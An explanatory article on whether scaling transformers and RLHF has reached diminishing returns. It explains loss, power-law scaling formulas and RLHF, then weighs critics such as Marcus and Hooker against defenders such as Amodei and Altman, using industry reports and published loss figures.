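# Have RLHF and transformer scaling hit diminishing returns? What the scaling curves show

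## Transformers, human feedback and what "diminishing returns" can mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict a vast body of text, one piece at a time. Later stages shape how it answers people, and the best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nearly all of these networks use a design called the transformer, and for years developers improved them mainly by building larger ones and training them on more text. Critics have said since 2022, and more loudly since November 2024, that this approach now brings diminishing returns. Developers answer that their scaling curves still hold. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly because people use "diminishing returns" in at least four ways.

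### Predicting the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining needs no human labels, because the right answer at each position is the token that actually comes next in the text.

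Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer for machine translation. Most earlier networks for language were recurrent: they worked through a sentence position by position, so the steps could not run in parallel, and information about a distant word had to pass through every step in between. The transformer relies on attention instead. From each token's current representation, a list of numbers, the network computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, which gives a high score where query and key match, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The token's new representation is the average of the values under those weights. In "The letter reached Anna late because she had moved", the representation of "she" can draw heavily on that of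 "Anna". For all tokens at once the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. When a transformer generates text, a mask gives all later positions a weight of zero, so that the network cannot look up the token it has to predict. Each layer runs several attention operations side by side and then puts every position through a small ordinary network, and a model stacks many such layers. Since the positions of a training text go through together, the work spreads well over parallel chips, and this helped transformers to grow.

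Researchers measure success in pretraining by the cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. At each position, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The reported figure is the average over many tokens of text held back from training. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, 3.0 if it gave one in 20, and 6.0 if it gave one in 400. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because even a perfect model couldn't be certain of the next word of a novel. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the loss in two. The irreducible loss estimates the unpredictability of the text itself (its entropy), and the reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities still are from the true ones.

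### The basic scaling formula

Developers count training compute in arithmetic operations. For pretraining, a good approximation is C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains that the factor is six because running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter per token, and working backward to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

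Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of transformers falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided that model and data grow together. The curve is a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. With the irreducible part written out it reads

L(C) = L0 + A·C^(-a)

Here L0 is the irreducible loss, the coefficient A sets how high the curve lies, and the exponent a sets how fast it falls. In an invented example, L0 is 1.5, the reducible loss starts at 1.0, and a is 0.1.

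| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | – |
| 10 | 0.79 | 2.29 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 2.13 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.90 | 0.10 |

Every tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by 0.79. A logarithmic axis turns equal factors into equal distances, so the points lie on a straight line with slope -a once L0 is subtracted. On ordinary axes, the same points drop steeply and then flatten, because each step requires an increase ten times as large as the one before and reduces the loss by less.

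Subtracting L0 matters because adding a constant to a power law makes it bend on logarithmic axes. The total loss therefore bends even when the reducible loss follows a power law exactly. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that a fit without the constant can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. The bend can also mislead readers of charts. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the compute curve in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study is not quite straight on logarithmic axes, and he concludes that the scaling is worse than a power law. He is right about the total loss, but the bend alone does not show that the reducible loss has departed from a power law.

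### RLHF, and two things that people confuse with it

A model that predicts web pages well does not necessarily answer questions well, because a likely continuation of a question may be another question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Their paper became the standard description of RLHF.

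It begins with demonstrations. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking yields many comparisons for little effort, since nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs.

The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score r(w) above the other answer's score r(l) by minimising -log σ(r(w) - r(l)), where σ is the S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. The difference between two scores gives the log of the odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other, so a difference of 1.1 means odds of about three to one. The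 labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model was trained on fairly noisy labels.

In the last step the language model, which the jargon of reinforcement learning calls the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

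r(x, y) - β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy gives to the answer and π₀(y|x) the probability under the model from which this step started. The second term is a fine for drifting, and β sets its size. Without it the policy could wander off to answers unlike any that people had ranked, where the reward model's scores mean little. Whether true quality then falls, and how soon, is a question about how far RLHF scales.

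RLHF had a large effect on which answers people preferred, but much less on what models knew. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained model and its RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Flat exam scores after more RLHF would therefore be weak evidence that RLHF has reached its limit, since it barely changed those scores in the first place.

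Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a relative of RLHF that *Tulu 3* (2024) named. RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution. A correct answer receives a fixed reward and a wrong one receives nothing. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes, this removes the need to collect human preference pairs and train a reward model. Automatic checkers still reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, which is the starting point of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). RLVR is used to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

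Those long chains use inference compute, the computation a model performs when it answers. A model can use more of it by reasoning for longer or making more attempts at the same problem. Inference compute does not change the model's parameters, so it is not training, and the operator pays for it again with every question. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it plotted accuracy on a mathematics competition against reinforcement learning compute in one panel and inference compute in another. Accuracy rose with both. Public debate often groups RLHF, RLVR and inference compute under "RL", so a finding about one is mistaken for a finding about the others.

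### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

The claim that scaling has hit diminishing returns may mean any of the following. The later sections specify which meaning applies.

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| Falling marginal returns | Does an extra unit of compute buy less than the unit before it? |
| Shortfall | Does the new model do worse than the curve fitted to earlier models predicted? |
| Ceiling | Is little left between the present result and the best possible one? |
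| Cost not repaid | Is the gain worth less than it cost? |

Every power law of this kind has diminishing marginal returns from its first point on. In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner illustrated this in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* with the example of someone who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks. Reading a hundred more would not even double that person's knowledge of economics. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that developers had measured this effect all along and had designed their models accordingly. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote. According to the Forethought essay, GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, for one perceptible leap each. Ord calls this "poor but predictable scaling". In this sense the answer to the question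 in the title is yes, but it was already yes in 2020, so diminishing returns of this kind cannot be what changed in 2024.

In the abstract of his post *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, Branwen argues that the phrase should be reserved for results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws. Detecting such a shortfall requires making a prediction first. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a power law with a constant term to smaller models, trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and accurately forecast the final loss shortly after GPT-4's training run had begun. OpenAI also forecast performance on programming problems, which it had sorted into six groups by difficulty. Most of these forecasts held, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group, which suggests that a model can fall short on one measure even when it matches the forecast on another.

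This makes reports of disappointing models hard to interpret. In his comments on the Econlib post, Branwen listed what the rumours of late 2024 might refer to. Training might have become unstable, or it might have run normally but the model learned less than planned. The model might predict text as well as expected while its benchmark scores don't improve, or the scores might rise while users notice no difference. The model might also have been too small a step, using, say, ten times the compute of GPT-4 when earlier generations had increased compute by far more. That last case would disappoint people even though the model matched the scaling curve, which predicts a modest gain from a modest increase in compute.

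A ceiling on performance is a separate matter. In pretraining, it is set by the irreducible loss, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) stresses that this floor on loss depends only on the task, so no larger model can get below it. It is hard to tell how close today's models are to it. Even with data from the largest language models of 2020, Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. They also found a reason not to read too much into a flattening loss. When they retrained transformers that generate small images to classify pictures, classification kept improving along a power law with model size, even at sizes where the image-generating loss had begun to level off towards its floor. The last small reductions in loss apparently carried a good deal of useful content. This result is about images and is only suggestive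 for text.

Loss can also level off because a developer has scaled only one input. Kaplan and colleagues used the term "diminishing returns" for what happens when the model grows and the data stay the same, or the reverse. A common formula for the loss is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the model's size, D is the amount of data and E is the irreducible loss. If D is fixed, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β however large the model becomes. More data would lower this plateau, so it is not a final limit.

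A loss curve can't show whether a gain is worth its cost, because it doesn't include prices. The Forethought essay says that progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures. It explains that companies keep spending because the financial value of a better model may rise much faster than its technical scores, and each generation may earn enough to pay for the next. Conversely, a model may reach exactly the loss its curve predicted and still lose its developer a great deal of money.

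## The view that scaling has stopped paying

In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in Nautilus called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and the title became this view's slogan. The essay opens with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years.

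In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in Fortune, Marcus (2025) looked back on that essay and picked out two arguments as its core. The first was that the prediction of words had scaled smoothly, but predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so a falling loss need not bring a machine any closer to understanding. The second was that the scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law, the long trend towards denser computer chips, arguably had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the essay by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, also mocked it, though he has since become a critic of scaling himself.

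Marcus's comparison with Moore's law implies that scaling will eventually fall short, but he didn't predict when. The next big test, a year later, went against him when GPT-4's loss matched OpenAI's forecast. No loss curve can refute his argument about comprehension, which is about a limit on what scaling can achieve. He now emphasizes that limit, and told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. In his Fortune article, he writes that "pure scaling" has failed but that scaling may still be part of the solution. This version is easier to defend but hard to test, because the leading companies now add reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning to their pretrained models instead of relying on scaling alone.

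### The reports of November 2024

In April 2024 Marcus argued that language models were already running into diminishing returns, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a publication on AI and capitalism. By that November, people inside the industry were saying similar things. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* credits The Information, Bloomberg and Reuters with reporting this, and the education company DeepLearning.AI summarised their findings in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. OpenAI released its next large model, which it had called Orion, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

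| Company | What the reports described | Who told the reporters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3 | Employees who had used or tested it |
| OpenAI | Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding | One employee |
| Google | The next Gemini improved more slowly than expected, despite more data and compute | Employees who declined to be named |
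| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Opus was late and did not perform as its size and cost had led people to expect | Anonymous insiders |
| Several laboratories | Delays and disappointing results in the race to outdo GPT-4 | Three people, cited by Reuters |

All of these reports rely on anonymous sources, but they agree across several outlets and several companies, so people inside probably were disappointed. It is less clear what disappointed them. Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship, and the employees compared its improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but neither standard was a forecast from a fitted curve.

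Gwern Branwen had raised the possibility that a model could stay on the scaling curve and still be too small a step to impress people, and the reported details about Orion fit this. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, so finishing the run would multiply its compute by four. On the invented curve used earlier, with an exponent of 0.1, a fourfold increase removes 13% of the reducible loss, while the seventyfold step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would remove 35%. This comparison is rough, because a run interrupted at a quarter is not equivalent to a finished smaller run. The claim about Claude 3.5 Opus is closer to a true shortfall because it compares performance with size and cost, but an outsider would need to know what Anthropic had predicted to judge it.

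The employees also offered explanations that, if correct, place the limit in the training data. They said that good training text was running out, and that Orion, which OpenAI had pretrained partly on synthetic data (text written by older models), had come to resemble those models too closely.

The most important of the few people who spoke under their own names was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the most influential believer in scaling. Reuters reported him as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" is Reuters' paraphrase; in the direct quotation he says that the 2010s were the age of scaling and that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." The Obsolete Newsletter adds that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its rivals and so had an interest in people believing this. He may still be right,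 but his remark isn't quite the admission against interest that many people took it for.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the company's Ignite conference in late 2024 that scaling laws "are not physical laws" and that some scepticism was healthy. Like Marcus, he compared them to Moore's law, but he did not say that they had failed, and he recommended inference compute as the next thing to scale. The investor Marc Andreessen said more bluntly that current models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Sophie Lebrecht, chief operating officer of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, told Tech Brew that her institute saw "sort of saturated performance" in pretraining but plenty of room for improvement in later stages. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had asked an audience in October whether anyone would really train models costing hundreds of billions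 of dollars, a doubt about cost that would apply even if every scaling curve held.

In December the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) described a new conventional wisdom that scaling up models was dead and inference compute had taken its place. He was recommending *Is AI progress slowing down?*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl that called this conclusion premature.

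### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker has argued for this view publicly. She worked at Google Brain, led the research lab of the AI company Cohere and now runs a start-up, Adaption Labs. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) used the argument to show that regulators should not judge a model's risk by its training compute. Her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* used it to criticize the industry's spending.

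Hooker first compares pairs of models whose weights anyone can download. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. To show that these pairs are not exceptions, she plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15%, and more and more large models scored below the best small one.

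Her first explanation is that developers improved their methods. They cleaned their data, trained small models on the outputs of larger ones (distillation), taught models to reason in steps and tuned them on human preferences, and most of this added little training compute. She also argues that increasing a model's size should bring smaller and smaller gains. Training minimises the average error, so a network learns common patterns early and rare ones late. A small network already has the common patterns, so most of the extra parameters in a large one go towards the rare ones, which she considers an inefficient way to learn a very small fraction of the data.

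The comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to quality across years and developers. Because the small models are newer and their developers used better recipes, the comparisons don't show that returns to size have flattened. Suppose a better recipe halves the coefficient A in the earlier formula and leaves the exponent at 0.1. The reducible loss would then be as follows.

| Model | Old recipe | New recipe |
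|---|---|---|
| Small (10 units of compute) | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Large (1,000 units of compute) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The new small model beats the old large one with a hundredth of the compute. Under both recipes, though, a hundredfold increase in compute removes the same 37% of the reducible loss, so the curve has moved down but its power-law exponent has not changed. The absolute gain from that increase does shrink from 0.29 to 0.15, which favours Hooker, because the better recipe leaves less loss to remove.

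Parameter counts also don't show how much data a model was trained on. In the best-known case of a smaller model beating a larger one, described in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Both were trained with the same compute, but Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. DeepMind built it to demonstrate a scaling law for how best to divide compute between model size and data, so a small model outperforming a larger one can be what a scaling law predicts.

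### Recipes held still

A fairer test compares large and small models from the same period, or plots performance against total compute instead of size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did both with several thousand open models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, and explicitly addressed Hooker's leaderboard argument. They estimated the attainable score, which only about 2% of comparable models exceed, rather than the average.

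They found that the answer depends on the task. By the end of their data, models with 13 billion parameters could score about 0.94 on a set of hard mathematics problems, up from 0.03 at the start. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test that relies heavily on knowledge, models of that size reached only 0.52, and larger models kept a clear lead. This fits Hooker's account of rare patterns fairly well, since a small network has no room for obscure facts. Whether making room for them is wasteful depends on what the model is for.

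Two further results count against her conclusion. Zhang and colleagues estimated how strongly the attainable score depends on parameter count, and the dependence grew over time on both tests, from 0.25 to 0.76 in mathematics and from 0.00 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. If returns to size had been shrinking, these numbers should have fallen. They are measured in log-odds of the score per unit of log size, which exaggerates small differences near a perfect score, so the MMLU-Pro figure is more informative. When the researchers measured scale by pretraining compute instead, the attainable score for a given amount of compute hardly changed between successive periods on four of six benchmarks. Part of the small models' improvement therefore seems to have come from training on more text, which is also a form of scaling. Mathematics was the main exception, where better methods kept raising the attainable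 score, mostly for models trained with large amounts of compute. These results are observational and come from open models, and they may not hold for a rare training recipe that does better than the rest.

There is some evidence of larger models doing worse than smaller ones in the same family, where training recipes are most alike. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems out of 1,485 (7.7%) on which models of up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1%, against 41.5% for models of at least 70 billion. The researchers selected these problems because the small models won, so the size of the gap is not very informative. The title suggests that the pattern is related to answer length, which is easier to fix than a failure to learn.

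### Returns to method against returns to size

Hooker has a better argument than the model pairs. Even if each recipe's curve keeps falling, a developer may reduce the error more by spending the next dollar on a better recipe than on a bigger model. She writes that breakthroughs in optimization and architecture "define the rate of return for a given unit of compute". This argument needs only the fourth meaning of diminishing returns, a gain that does not repay its cost, and it is compatible with every power law in the literature. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) makes the same economic case and also objects on environmental grounds that demand for compute grows faster than performance. Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi make a similar argument based on how small the exponents are.

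In February 2026 she went further, telling The Indian Express in *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* that "just making the model bigger is done." She also called the scaling laws broken and the transformer dead. When the interviewer reminded her that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still saw gains from pretraining, she answered more mildly that even if some gains remain, nobody will quadruple the size of a model next year, as developers once did routinely. That is a claim about cost, and it fits poorly with her claim that the scaling laws are broken. She agreed with Amodei that reinforcement learning still brings gains, and said these are far larger per unit of compute than the gains from pretraining. Her company works on models that adapt after training, so she too has a stake in the answer.

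The economic argument is plausible, but it treats method and size as alternatives when they often work together. Distillation, one of the methods on her list, requires a larger model to learn from, so some small models are good partly because someone else trained a large one. A better recipe also makes each further unit of compute more productive at a given level of performance, which can be a reason to buy more compute. Conversely, *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that poor allocation wastes more compute as runs grow. The high return on reinforcement learning may also partly reflect how little compute developers had put into it at first; Toby Ord argues that it scales worse than pretraining.

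### Forecasts that can now be checked

Much of this view consists of judgements about the present, but some of its proponents also made predictions. In June 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter predicted that the next generation of models would not bring nearly as big a jump as GPT-4 had. Accounts of Orion five months later supported this prediction for pretraining. The newsletter also expected investment to collapse if scaling hit a wall. In February 2025 Marcus similarly predicted "a major correction, possibly soon". That correction may still come, but it had not come eleven months later, when the investor Dubach wrote *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. He found the largest cloud companies committing another $500 billion to AI hardware, and remarked that betting against scaling had ruined people for three years.

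Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, claimed that compute was growing 10 to 100 times while accuracy "barely moves". This is true of any benchmark on which models already score near the top, because accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. But the claim does not hold in general, even for the open models that Zhang and colleagues tested up to March 2026, whose attainable score in hard mathematics was still rising at the largest budgets.

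Hooker wrote in 2024 that many signs suggested the next significant gain in efficiency would require an entirely different architecture. But by her own account in 2026, reinforcement learning and inference compute had delivered large returns in models that were still transformers. Her forecast that nobody will quadruple a model's size is unresolved and will be hard to check because the leading companies rarely publish parameter counts. Epoch AI inferred the sizes indirectly in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* and also concluded that leading models had shrunk after GPT-4, but it did not expect the shrinking to continue.

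## The view that the curves still hold

Defenders of scaling accept that each improvement costs far more than the one before. They argue that improvements still arrive at a steady pace because developers keep multiplying the compute they use. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, imagined a model that costs $1 million to train and solves 20% of important coding tasks. A $10 million model might solve 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

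### Steady gains at rising cost

The table below continues his pattern and adds dates, on the assumption that spending grows tenfold every two years. All the numbers are invented.

| Year | Training cost | Tasks solved | Extra cost per additional percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | 20% | – |
| 2 | $10 million | 40% | $0.45 million |
| 4 | $100 million | 60% | $4.5 million |
| 6 | $1 billion | 80% | $45 million |
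| 8 | $10 billion | 100% | $450 million |

Scores in the table rise steadily, by 20 points every two years, but the last column shows that the resources needed per point grow tenfold at each step. Marginal returns therefore diminish from the second row on. Defenders don't dispute this, but they deny that models have fallen short of the curve.

The pattern has to end at 100%, so steady gains can only continue on a scale without a top or on a succession of harder tests. Sam Altman of OpenAI used an open-ended scale in *Three Observations* (February 2025), where he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He chiefly meant training compute, data and inference compute, but he gave no unit for intelligence. His rule implies a fixed gain in intelligence for each tenfold increase in resources. The power law for loss doesn't imply this,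 since each tenfold increase reduces loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last. His rule therefore needs a further assumption about how much ability improves as loss falls.

The other half of the argument is that compute keeps growing. In November 2024 Amodei guessed that the leading companies were working at a scale of roughly $1 billion per model, and he expected them to aim for $100 billion clusters by 2027. Methods are also improving. Amodei calls an improvement that halves the compute needed for a given result a "2x compute multiplier", and he guessed that such improvements, together with better hardware, multiplied the effect of spending by about four each year, or 16 over two years. If spending also grew tenfold in that time, the combined effect would equal a 160-fold increase in spending, or 2.2 tenfold steps instead of one.

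This helps explain why progress has looked so steady, but it also makes progress over time weak evidence about the scaling curve. If the return on extra compute fell while methods improved faster, a chart of progress by date could look the same.

Altman responded to the rising cost by arguing that the economic value of steadily increasing intelligence grows super-exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. He gave no figures for this growth in value, which would have to be rapid. If each step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the last, its value must also grow about tenfold per step, or the cost will eventually overtake it. Cheaper methods lower the required growth somewhat.

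### "There is no wall"

Altman posted these four words on 14 November 2024, the week the press reported disappointment with OpenAI's Orion. In *AI Quotation of the Year*, O'Toole (2024) wrote that the post needs context, and took it to mean that AI would keep advancing towards superhuman ability with the help of new chips and better algorithms. On that reading, Altman could be right even if pretraining had levelled off.

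Three days earlier, Amodei had given a fuller and less certain answer in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), where he says that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the belief that the next two years will resemble the last ten. He bases that inference on how past objections turned out. Sceptics had said that networks would master syntax but not meaning, then that they could write a sentence but not a paragraph, and most recently that the data would run out or that models can't reason. Each time, he says, developers found a way around the problem or scaling removed it. He compares model size, training time and data to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops when any one of them runs out. He considers a shortage of data possible but does not expect one.

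He also recalls cases in which numerical instability made performance seem to level off, until researchers fixed the instability and performance improved again. A plateau can therefore result from a fault in one training run. But a defender of scaling can explain any plateau this way until someone has looked for the fault and failed to find it.

Amodei's guess about why scaling works starts from nearly the same idea that Sara Hooker uses to argue against it, that larger networks mostly learn rarer patterns. He suggests that patterns range smoothly from common to rare, which would explain why performance improves smoothly, and that the rarer ones include much of what matters, such as whether a paragraph makes sense. He calls the idea "pure speculation".

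He said "scaling laws" is a misnomer because they are only "empirical regularities", in a passage that Willison copied from Bloomberg's report. He was betting that they would hold but wasn't certain. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes him as seeing no evidence of levelling off but admitting that progress "could stop at any time". This claim is much weaker than "there is no wall" and easier to defend.

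Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, conceded more in a passage that Willison posted on 23 December 2024. Clark accepted that scaling was hitting a wall in a very narrow sense, since larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He called the claim false in a larger sense because developers could now scale inference compute as well as training. That reasonably describes how the field had changed, but it broadens "scaling" to include inference, so the curve for pretraining can flatten even if the curve for all compute combined does not.

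In January 2026 Amodei wrote that behind the public's changing moods there was a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, objected in his notes on the essay that this treats scaling laws as jagged in detail but smooth overall, much as people had reinterpreted Moore's law so they could say it still held. The objection is persuasive when the curve has no fixed axes. A month later Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "we are near the end of the exponential". SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* explains that he meant AI was approaching the point where it outperforms people at any cognitive task, not that progress was slowing.

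Google's main statement came from Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, when Gemini 3 launched in November 2025. He credited better pretraining and post-training, said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any Google had seen, and saw no limit ahead. The investor Tunguz took this as proof that the pretraining scaling laws still held. He also wrote that both models had one trillion parameters, whereas the investment firm Bridgewater described Gemini 3 as significantly bigger than its recent predecessors. If Tunguz is right about the size, the improvement came from more data or better methods and is little evidence of the return on larger models. If Bridgewater is right, size may have helped, but nobody outside Google can separate its effect from that of the new methods.

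At a question session with Jeff Dean and the Gemini team at the NeurIPS conference that winter, someone asked whether pretraining data were running out and scaling had hit a wall. According to gdymind's notes, the reply was "I don't quite buy it", because Gemini had trained on only some of the video data.

### Meta's comparison of two recipes

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a measurement of how efficiently the company's new pretraining recipe uses compute. Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining, changing the architecture, optimization and data selection. To test the new recipe, its researchers trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them and calculated how much compute the recipe needs to reach a given level of performance. They compared this with the compute needed by Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. According to Meta, the new recipe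 reaches the same capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

The power law for the reducible loss, R = A·C^(-a), helps to show how much that is. Solved for the compute needed to reach a chosen R, it reads

C = (A / R)^(1/a)

When two recipes share the exponent a, the old one needs (A_old / A_new)^(1/a) times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss. With a = 0.1, a tenfold saving requires A to fall by only 21%, so "ten times less compute" and "a fifth less reducible loss for the same compute" would describe the same improvement. On a flatter curve, a given percentage reduction in reducible loss equals a larger compute saving, so it looks more impressive when a company expresses it that way.

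Meta's compute saving means that the new curve lies below the old one, at least where the researchers compared them, but it doesn't show that the curve remains straight. The advantage could change with scale if the exponents differ. Suppose, in another invented example, that the old recipe follows 1.00·C^(-0.10) and the new one 0.75·C^(-0.08). At one unit of compute, the new recipe matches what the old one would need 18 units to reach. At 10,000 units the advantage has shrunk to a factor of 2.8, and it disappears a little below two million. Researchers can detect this with small models if the fit is good enough to pin down the exponents. Meta's text gives no exponents, compute budgets or loss values, so readers can't check whether this applies to its result.

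The choice of baseline matters too. Meta released the baseline, Llama 4 Maverick, a year before Muse Spark. At Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement per year, a more than tenfold gain in efficiency would mean either that Meta had improved unusually fast or that its old recipe had been behind. Meta says Muse Spark is also significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison", which partly addresses this concern. But Meta's closest rivals don't make their base models available. *Life After Llama* (2026) lists Muse Spark's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

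Meta has a plan that would test the extrapolation. Fortune (2026) describes its "scaling ladder", in which each generation of model validates the last before the company goes further. Muse Spark is the first generation, so the evidence about larger models has to come from whether later generations match Meta's predictions.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

In November 2026 OpenAI released a series of pretraining losses for its commercial models, which outsiders had long lacked. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and to agree on safety limits. He calls it "log-perplexity", which means cross-entropy loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training.

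| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A 2026 model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column converts each loss L into e^(-L), the geometric mean of the probabilities. These losses are low because code is more predictable than prose.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the author and teacher Raschka took the figures as confirmation of his title. They do rule out a ceiling at OpenAI's 2024 level, at least for this kind of text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), however, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from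 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The people who spoke of a plateau in late 2024 may thus have described OpenAI's base models quite accurately, even though the plateau later ended.

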